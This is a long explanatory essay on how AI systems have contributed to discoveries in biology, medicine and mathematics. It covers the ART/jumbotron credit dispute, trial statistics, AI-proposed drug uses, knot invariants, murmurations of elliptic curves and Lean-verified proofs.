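The preprint also describes repeat runs that missed the pattern, so finding it depended partly on luck, and a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. If one run has a 20% chance of finding a given pattern, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. Ten runs of 21 hours each would be feasible, but people would then have up to 200 reports to review.

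### What the laboratory confirmed

Human scientists carried out all the experiments. When the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array is highly active and its RNA appears as separate short pieces. Yoon and colleagues suggest that these RNAs may direct the enzyme. CRISPR works in a broadly similar way, with short RNAs from its array guiding the cutting enzyme to its target.

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* lists what remains unknown: whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the array's RNAs, and what the virus gains from the system. The experiments therefore support the claim that the array is a real biological unit, but they reveal very little about its mechanism and provide no evidence of gene editing.

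Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was preliminary but might have uses in gene therapy. Shares in gene-editing companies fell as investors reacted to a similarity between two arrangements of DNA, before anyone knew what the new arrangement did.

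### ART or jumbotrons

Parts of the system were already known. In 2021, a paper in the *Journal of Virology* described the reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, along with a stretch of DNA beside it that doesn't code for protein. Claude may have been the first to see that this stretch consists of repeats, connect it to the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family. Anthropic named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

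Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system, which it calls "jumbotrons", for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He says they used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude located by itself.

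The name "ART" emphasises the array, and so the resemblance to CRISPR, while "Jumbotrons" emphasises the viruses and presumably alludes to retrons, a known class of bacterial systems built around a reverse transcriptase. Biologists who think of the system as a relative of retrons may try different experiments from those who think of it as a kind of CRISPR. Until someone finds the mechanism, nobody can say which name better describes what the system does.

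Mestre had also used Claude throughout his doctoral research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the new finding matched that work. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

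Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he offers two explanations. Information about his research may have entered Claude's training data, or people may have guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

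Claude may instead have found the system independently. The DNA sequences and the 2021 description of the enzyme were public, and two groups that look at the same data may well see the same repeats. The runs that missed the pattern are weak evidence against a leak. A model that had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts should have found it more reliably, but models often fail to use things they have learned. Outsiders would need the full prompts, the session records and an audit of the training data to settle the matter. Mathematicians have made similar complaints about credit against OpenAI.

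### How biologists have responded

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the preliminary results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or show how the system works. These views are compatible because Zhang was commenting on the pattern, while Engelhart was commenting on the mechanism.

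They disagree more about autonomy. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real shift that Claude received only a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Experts chose an enzyme family where discoveries were likely, and knew what to do with a promising report. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, they had solved much of the hard problem before the search began, though Claude noticed a feature nobody had told it to look for.

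Amodei has also said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. If so, the databases may contain more of these systems, and finding out what they do will be the slow part of the work. Sudre says that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

### The argument that better concepts speed cures

Some people hope that AI will speed up the later steps as well, by giving medicine better concepts. Their argument depends on five premises:

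- Medicine classifies many diseases poorly, so one diagnosis covers patients with different underlying problems.
- Better categories would reveal better targets for drugs.
- AI systems can find such categories.
- Doctors and drug developers can act on them.
- Clinical trials will confirm that patients benefit.

There is strong evidence that one diagnosis can cover several diseases. The antibody mepolizumab blocks a signal that certain white blood cells, eosinophils, need to survive. In 2007, a trial in 362 people with asthma found no clear benefit. A later trial of the same drug selected patients more narrowly, enrolling 61 people with severe asthma and persistently high eosinophil counts, and found that it cut severe attacks from 3.4 to 2.0 per person over a year.

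Simple arithmetic shows how much a poor category can hide. Suppose that 20% of patients recover without treatment, and that a drug raises this to 60% in a quarter of patients but does nothing for the rest. A trial that enrols everyone will see recovery rise from 20% to only 30%. The number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the recovery rates without and with the drug. (The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance.)

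| Patients enrolled | Recovery without and with the drug | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the diagnosis | 20% and 30% | 290 |
| A group in which half have the right subtype | 20% and 40% | 78 |
| Only those with the right subtype | 20% and 60% | 20 |

Even a category that is wrong about half the patients would cut the size of the trial by nearly three-quarters. So an AI-derived category could be useful well before it was accurate, if some patients do respond differently.

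### What cancer subtypes gained, and where they failed

The best evidence that new categories can lead to treatments comes from cancer. Some breast tumours have extra copies of the HER2 gene. In 1987, Dennis Slamon and colleagues found that patients whose tumours had many extra copies relapsed sooner and died earlier. Drug developers then made trastuzumab, an antibody that attaches to the HER2 protein. US regulators approved it in 1998 for advanced disease, and trials reported in 2005 showed that adding it to chemotherapy roughly halved recurrences in early HER2-positive cancer. Here the category, the mechanism and the target all involved the same protein.

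A real pattern in biological data may not lead to an effective treatment until researchers understand the mechanism behind it. About half of melanomas with a particular mutation in the gene BRAF shrink when patients take vemurafenib, which blocks the mutant protein. Bowel cancers can have the same mutation, but only one of 21 patients with such cancers responded to the drug. In bowel cancer cells, blocking BRAF causes another protein, EGFR, to switch the growth signal back on. Once researchers understood this, they combined a BRAF blocker with an EGFR blocker, which helps patients.

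A category can also predict survival without leading to an effective treatment. In 2000, researchers used gene activity to divide a common lymphoma into two types with very different survival rates. Ibrutinib blocks a signal important in the more dangerous type, so drug developers had good reason to expect it to help those patients. But in a trial of 838 people selected for having that type, adding ibrutinib to standard treatment brought no overall benefit. A later analysis suggested that patients under 60 did benefit, which may mean that the type needs to be divided further, or may be a chance result.

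Metformin shows that a treatment can work before researchers agree on its mechanism. Doctors have used it for type 2 diabetes since 1957, but researchers still disagree about how it works. They have proposed that it interferes with energy production in the liver, that it activates an enzyme that responds to low energy in cells, and that it acts mainly in the gut. Even so, the UK Prospective Diabetes Study reported in 1998 that overweight patients assigned to metformin were 36% less likely to die during the study than those who received mainly dietary advice.

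So we can find a treatment without understanding its mechanism, and searching directly for drugs that work may sometimes be faster. But not understanding how a drug works can put patients at risk. Phenformin, a close chemical relative of metformin, caused a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood much more often than metformin, and many countries withdrew it in the 1970s. A better understanding of both drugs might have let chemists predict this difference before patients died.

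Knowledge of causes does seem to help across many diseases. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. This supports the premise about targets, although the evidence concerns particular genes rather than new disease categories.

### Can AI find the categories?

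The evidence for this premise is much weaker. The DNA-fragment result from Goodfire and Prima Mente is an unconfirmed lead about detecting Alzheimer's disease. It does not divide patients into groups that need different treatments.

Type 2 diabetes gives a more direct test, with simpler algorithms. In 2018, Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues applied clustering, which groups similar patients together, to six measurements from 8,980 Swedes with newly diagnosed diabetes. They found five groups, and people in the most insulin-resistant one had a higher risk of kidney disease, which suggested that the groups were a better way to divide up the disease. In 2019, John Dennis and colleagues used clinical trial data to compare the groups with simple models based on ordinary measurements, such as age, weight and blood sugar. The simple models were better at predicting which drug would work best for a patient.

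Clustering always returns groups, even if the patients lie on a continuum. In that case, grouping them discards information about how patients within each group differ. A new AI-derived disease category should therefore have to outperform the measurements it was built from, just as a virtual cell should have to outperform simple addition.

A category also has to be usable. A hospital laboratory can test a tumour for HER2, and a doctor can explain the result to a patient. A category defined by thousands of measurements needs an expensive test that gives the same result in every hospital, and a drug that affects patients in that category differently from other patients. If the category has no short description, doctors may be unable to tell when it has failed.

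### Robin and Co-Scientist

Two AI systems described in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 have gone further towards treatments, mainly by proposing new uses for existing drugs. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built Robin, and Google built Co-Scientist. In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine describes a discovery cycle "with AI involved in every step", which is only loosely true because people still handled the cells and drugs.

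| Stage | Robin | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Proposing mechanisms or drugs | AI | AI |
| Choosing what to test | AI ranked the options and people selected from them | AI ranked the options and specialists selected from them |
| Doing the experiments | People | People |
| Analysing the results | AI, with instructions from people | People |

Robin worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. In this disease, support cells at the back of the eye become worse at clearing away waste. Robin's literature agents, Crow and Falcon, read published research and proposed helping the cells do this. Robin then suggested drugs, and people tested some of them on cultured cells. Its data-analysis agent, Finch, found that the compound Y-27632 made the cells clear more waste. Robin next proposed measuring gene activity in the treated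 cells. People ran that experiment, and Finch found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats. In another round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a related drug already used in Japan as eye drops for glaucoma, which also made the cells clear more waste.

This work offers a possible mechanism as well as a list of drugs. But a change in the activity of ABCA1 does not show that the gene causes the benefit. To test that, researchers would have to block the gene and see whether the drug stopped working. Clearing more waste in a dish also does not show that ripasudil preserves patients' sight. A trial would be easier to start than for a new drug, because doctors already know a good deal about ripasudil's safety.

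Co-Scientist uses several agents to generate hypotheses, criticise them and combine the better ones. It ranks them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points implies about a 76% chance. In chess, the board decides who wins. Here, a language model does, so a high rating measures how convincing the idea seems to the model. Only an experiment can show whether it is right.

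Google's collaborators tested Co-Scientist on three problems:

- Acute myeloid leukaemia: specialists reviewed its suggestions for reusing drugs, and several drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The system also suggested KIRA6, an experimental compound, which inhibited them too.
- Liver fibrosis: Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested drugs that fitted its suggestions on miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of the three proposed kinds of target reduced scarring. One of them, vorinostat, is already a cancer medicine.
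- Bacterial gene transfer: José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between distantly related bacteria. Within days, Co-Scientist proposed that they borrow tails from different viruses. The group had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it.

The bacterial result is the most striking because the group already had experimental evidence for the answer. It is less independent than it sounds, since an earlier paper by the same group had reported that these pieces of DNA use viral tails, and the researchers had supplied background from their own work. Penadés has said that the relevant information was already published but scattered. Bringing it together is useful, and people had not found that easy. The fibrosis result also drew criticism, because researchers already knew that these kinds of drugs could reduce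 scarring.

Both systems wrote their hypotheses in terms of known genes, drugs and cell functions, so laboratories could act on them immediately. For the same reason, the two systems barely test the premise about new categories. They show that AI can search biology's existing concepts quickly. It is still unknown whether AI can improve those concepts in ways that help patients.

### AI-derived drugs in clinical trials

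On a broad definition, the most advanced AI-derived drug is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed with physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the drug, announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that regulators require, and that the company planned to apply for approval. The computers helped to find a good molecule but did not provide a new idea about the disease. Researchers already knew the target, an immune protein called TYK2, and another company was already selling a drug that blocks it.

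Rentosertib, a drug intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test. In this disease, scarring slowly destroys the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the drug. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose over 12 weeks by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

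That is encouraging, but only 18 patients received that dose and 17 received placebo. Based on the published confidence intervals, the difference of about 119 millilitres is roughly 1.8 standard errors from zero, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial was mainly designed to check safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Rentosertib will need a positive phase 3 result, usually from a trial that follows patients for about a year, before anyone can say that AI has found a target for a drug that treats this disease.

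### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei made the best-known forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that biology and medicine might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years once AI systems outperformed leading scientists in most fields. At the Security Council in September 2026, he predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, but his essay takes seriously the limits set by slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things and the length of trials.

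Trials are the clearest of these limits. Suppose a treatment takes 5 years of laboratory research and then 10 years of trials and review. Making the research ten times as fast reduces the total from 15 years to 10.5, so the treatment arrives only about 1.4 times as fast. AI could still produce many more treatments by running more projects at once, but each project would need patients and money.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects, and that better drugs would be quicker to test. The table of trial sizes above supports him, since detecting a strong effect in the right patients takes far fewer people. Safety and long-term benefits are harder to test quickly. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that the side effect occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. And if a disease takes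 ten years to cause blindness, a one-year trial can't directly show that a drug prevents blindness.

Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring something that changes before the outcome they care about, such as the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. Whether this works depends on having the right concept. In the 1980s, doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and many gave drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took placebo. Like William Farr's elevation law, the extra beats predicted deaths well but were a poor guide to preventing them. An AI system could find thousands of such predictors.

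More data may help, but only if it is the right kind. gu-log's *Anthropic Launched a Science Blog* (2026) describes a project involving Anthropic and Basecamp Research that aims to collect DNA from more than 100 million species. That should reveal many more systems like ART, but it will not show how a person with a given disease responds to a drug, which researchers have to measure in patients. Laboratory work is also hard to automate. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

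Faster research does not guarantee more treatments. In a paper on AI and cures, OpenAI acknowledges that biomedical research has become steadily less productive. Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a trend they named Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over the same period, sequencing DNA and screening chemicals became enormously cheaper.

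*When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell's later paper with Jim Bosley, suggests that better concepts could help by making laboratory tests more predictive. It models drug discovery as a search for rare successes, using tests that only partly predict what will happen in patients. In this model, raising the correlation between the test and the clinical result by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. An AI system that helped biologists choose cells, animals or measurements that better represent a human disease could therefore bring a very large gain. But biologists would have to compare the new tests with results in patients, and the clinical trials that produce those results would still take as long.

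## Mathematics: definitions and conjectures suggested by machine learning

Mathematicians can test a new concept much faster than medical researchers can test a new disease category, which may need years of trials to show whether it helps patients. A computer can calculate millions of exact examples, and a proof can settle whether a pattern always holds. In two discoveries, one about knots and the other about elliptic curves, researchers used fairly simple models to find where to look, then formed the concept themselves.

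### Predicting a knot's signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Two loops are the same knot if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. This is hard to judge by eye, so mathematicians calculate invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is arranged.

One invariant is the signature, σ. To calculate it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot and record in a square table how loops on that surface wind around one another. They then subtract the number of negative eigenvalues (numbers that summarise the table) from the number of positive ones. The signature is always even. It is 0 for an untangled loop and 2 or −2 for the simplest knot, depending on which way the knot is tied.

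Other invariants come from hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. The space around most knots has exactly one such geometry, so its volume and other measurements are invariants of the knot.

A team of DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds of knot invariant. They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from geometric measurements (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021). On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest possible error. The predictions showed that there was a link, but not what it was.

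To find out, they used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a network's output. For each measurement xᵢ, they calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error. A large rᵢ means that a slight change in that measurement would change the error a lot. Three measurements stood out, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original.

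### Defining the natural slope

All three measurements describe the tube formed by thickening the knot's string until it touches itself. In hyperbolic geometry, the tube's surface is flat. Cutting it once around the tube (along the meridian) and once along the knot (along the longitude) opens it into a parallelogram.

Now draw the parallelogram on a graph, with the longitude running along the horizontal axis from 0. The length of this side is the longitudinal translation, λ. The other side runs from 0 to a point (a, b), which mathematicians write as the complex number μ = a + bi and call the meridional translation. The three measurements were λ, a and b. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

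slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²),

where Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle. It also has a meaning on the tube itself. Someone who leaves the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead will eventually meet the meridian again. They will have gone once along the knot, minus some number of turns around the tube, and that number is the natural slope.

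Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) give several examples in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. For the knot 12a52, λ = 27.723 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i, so the slope is 27.723 × (−1.284) / (1.284² + 0.515²), or about −18.6.

| Knot | Signature, σ | 2σ | Natural slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 12a52 | −8 | −16 | −18.6 |
| (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot | −8 | −16 | −18.2 |

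The slope is roughly twice the signature. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the original network. The new definition therefore seems to capture everything the network had learned about the signature from the geometry.

### A false conjecture and its repair

The mathematicians first conjectured that the knot's hyperbolic volume, vol, limits the gap between the two quantities:

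|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for every knot. This agreed with several large datasets, including one of about 1.7 million knots. But they then built about 36,000 knots from repeated braids, specifically to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

If three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are given q full twists, then as q grows the slope changes by about −9q but 2σ changes by only about −8q, so the gap between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so the conjectured bound fails for any choice of c₁ and c₂. Random knots presumably contain few such long runs of twists, which would explain why the problem did not appear in the first datasets.

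The correction uses another of the measurements that attribution had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, inj. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as the scale of the narrowest point in the space around the knot. Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path in that space, which makes the injectivity radius small. The team proved that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

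|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³.

As the twists increase, inj shrinks, which raises the limit enough to allow for the larger gap. In most knots inj is not very small. In all the examples they calculated, c = 0.234 was enough, and they conjecture that 0.3 is enough for every knot.

The proof also shows why the slope matters. Davies and colleagues cut the space around the knot into tetrahedra and show that their number is at most a constant times vol / inj³. From these pieces they build a fairly simple surface whose edge runs along the knot and winds around the tube n times, where n is the even number closest to the slope. By a 1978 theorem of Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland, the signature equals n/2 plus a correction, which is small because the surface is fairly simple. Since n is close to the slope, the signature is close to half the slope.

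### How much did the network contribute?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the original paper greatly overstated the network's role. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result. He also objects to the claim that the network guided intuition, since it mainly ruled out many possible conjectures and marked a few as worth studying.

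The team's own account of the proof gives him some support. It describes early scatter plots of various invariants, in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and a, the real part of μ. A good statistician might have started from the same plot. But the network was still useful, because the mathematicians could use its 78% accuracy to estimate roughly how much there was to find, and so judge when their definition was good enough.

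Davis accepts that the network contributed much more to the same paper's second result, which concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. Mathematicians attach these polynomials to pairs of permutations. A 40-year-old conjecture held that one can calculate each polynomial from an unlabelled diagram, but some diagrams have hundreds of thousands of points. Attribution showed that a network relied unusually often on one type of connection, although it had never seen the labels that distinguish the types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each diagram into a many-dimensional cube and a smaller diagram of the same kind. They proved a formula based on one such split and conjectured that every such split gives the right answer. In 2021 they had checked the conjecture on about three million diagrams but had not proved it.

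Nobody has to trust the network in either case. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that the justification for the theorem about knots did not depend on believing that the network had found a real connection. A misleading attribution would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time. In biology, where no proof is available, a misleading feature can go undetected for much longer.

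### The murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists ask how many solutions it has in fractions, which the curve's rank measures. The rank is 0 if there are finitely many solutions, and larger ranks mean larger infinite families. The example above has rank 1. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

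An easier task is to count solutions modulo a prime p, which means that both sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by p. One would expect about p solutions, and the difference is

aₚ = p − (number of solutions modulo p).

The example has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = −5. Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, which makes aₚ negative.

In 2022, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over many curves. They grouped the curves by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and by whether the rank was even or odd. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages for conductors from 200 to 400, some of which are below.

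| Prime p | 2 | 13 | 29 | 53 | 67 | 83 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average aₚ, even rank | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.04 | −1.48 | −1.65 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Average aₚ, odd rank | −0.24 | −2.26 | −0.97 | 1.51 | 0.32 | −0.19 | −1.79 |

At small primes, the odd-rank curves have more solutions, as expected. Around p = 53 the order reverses, and by p = 97 it has switched back. With more curves, the averages form two smooth waves that roughly mirror each other. The discoverers named them murmurations, after swirling flocks of starlings.

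The waves also keep their shape at different scales. If the conductors double, the peaks and crossings move to primes about twice as large, even though the two sets of curves share no members. This surprised number theorists, who had studied databases of these curves for years. Experts at a 2023 workshop said the pattern could have been spotted in data from the 1950s.

Machine learning led to the discovery indirectly. The researchers represented each curve as a list of its aₚ values and trained a simple classifier to predict its rank. The classifier distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with about 96% precision, which suggested that the two groups of lists had different centres. The researchers then calculated those centres, which are the averages in the table. Principal component analysis, another standard method, finds the direction in which data vary most, and it gave the same wave without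 using the ranks.

More sophisticated tools would have been less helpful. He and colleagues report that attribution methods also detect the murmurations, but that their output mostly reflects a formula number theorists already knew. Attribution shows what a network uses, which people may have known for decades.

The choice of representation also mattered. Kumar (2026), in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, notes that the waves disappear from these simple averages when one groups curves by height, which measures the size of the numbers in their equations, instead of by conductor.

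### What mathematicians have proved since

The first proofs concerned objects related to elliptic curves. Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for murmurations of modular forms, a much larger family of functions that includes one for every elliptic curve. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) lists several other families that have murmurations, and *Murmurations in the depth aspect* (Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for a further family of modular forms. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that these families came first because mathematicians have exact formulas, called trace formulas, for the averages they need.

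In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Alex Cowan derived a form of murmurations for elliptic curves by assuming several unproved conjectures. Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland then proved a partial result without such assumptions. They ordered the curves by height and recovered the waves by first averaging over a range for each curve. They also conjectured a full formula, which depends on the prime divided by the conductor. If correct, the formula would explain why the waves keep their shape at different scales.

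Kumar's paper, which began as a Princeton undergraduate project, shows how narrow that range can be for a simpler version of the sum that does not single out primes. Kumar declares in the paper that he wrote it without AI. No one has yet proved the pattern that He and colleagues first saw, with curves ordered by conductor.

### Why these searches worked

Both teams had plenty of exact data. Existing software could produce millions of knots and their invariants, and number theorists had already compiled a large public database of elliptic curves. The models also needed little computing power, and Davies and colleagues could train theirs within hours on one graphics processor. People had chosen the questions, which were whether geometry might predict the signature and whether aₚ might predict the rank.

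The patterns were also simple enough to name. The signature depended mainly on three numbers, and a murmuration is a single wave. If hundreds of measurements had mattered about equally, attribution would have produced a long list and probably no definition. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs large datasets and patterns that appear in examples small enough to calculate, but much of mathematics has neither.

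### Has AI invented a mathematical concept?

Language models are now far more capable than the networks in these two cases. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026. But solving a problem is different from finding the definitions that make it easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were right.

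Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, thinks AI still lacks this second ability. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), published after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, he said that we are still not seeing "leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". He added that AI companies might target this next. In the same article, Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University said the AI had followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for many years.

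András Juhász, who helped to define the natural slope, observes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that most mathematicians used to value solving problems above building theories. He says that some now claim theories are what really matter and that AI is not yet good at building them, but he warns that "even that might soon change".

The best evidence against Abouzaid's view is a technique from an internal OpenAI model, which in May 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the counterexample and wrote it up, and that Sawin then improved the result. *A new 'golden age' of mathematics may be dawning* (kolaking, 2026) reports that within a week people adapted the proof's central technique to settle another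 well-known problem, the sum-product conjecture.

People here took an idea from a machine's work and used it on a new problem, much as the chess grandmasters did in their test. But the proof also built on earlier mathematics, so it is hard to say how much of the technique was new. Douglas Lenat's program raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because many of its concepts were already implicit in its programming language. A language model has learned from much of the published literature, so it is much harder to determine what it started with.

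AI systems can also propose conjectures. The same article describes work in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. An AI system conjectured a general pattern from the results of computer searches and then proved it.

The division of labour is sometimes clearer. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, says he found its central chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). By this account, the concept behind the chain came from him, though he does not yet fully understand other parts of the proof that Claude worked out.

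Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science goes further, saying in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's internal model has "solved entire research programmes". Even if he is right, a model could complete a programme using only the definitions of the programme's founders.

A convincing example would be a new definition, produced by a model, that made other results easier to state or prove. AI companies have less reason to look for one than to solve famous problems, because a proof is either right or wrong, while it may take years to learn whether a definition is useful. Such definitions may already exist in the thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs that mathematicians have not yet worked through.

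## Mathematics: proofs that are verified before anyone understands them

Mathematicians can be confident that many of these unread proofs are correct, because a proof assistant has checked every logical step. AI systems mostly use one called Lean.

### What Lean checks and what people must check

Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For instance, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that every function in it receives an input of the right type.

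A small piece of code called the kernel does this checking. People and AI systems can use any method to find a proof, because the kernel still has to check it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that users can also export a finished proof and check it independently. Independent checks are useful because Lean, like any software, has had bugs. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

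The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone trying to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, might write that for every N there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic, this states the conjecture correctly. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it gives 0, so any two primes with p < q meet the condition. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof, because the statement as written is true and easy to prove.

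People also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, even the theorem they want to prove, and it has a placeholder, "sorry", for any missing step. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. Ordinary theorems rely on at most three: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that grouping objects as equivalent makes them equal.

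### A manuscript that specialists could not learn from

On 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

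where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with the velocity growing without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that does this. The fluid starts at rest, and its kinetic energy stays bounded even as its velocity becomes infinite. Any incompressible flow solves the equations if one defines the force f as whatever is left over, so it is easy to write down a flow that breaks down under a force that also becomes infinite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Judging by its section titles, the manuscript starts with an approximate flow and corrects it repeatedly until the leftover can serve as a smooth force.

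The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one would settle it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's proof establishes statements C and D. Both allow an outside force, so the proof does not show whether a fluid can break down without one.

Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that the search took 88 hours and that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

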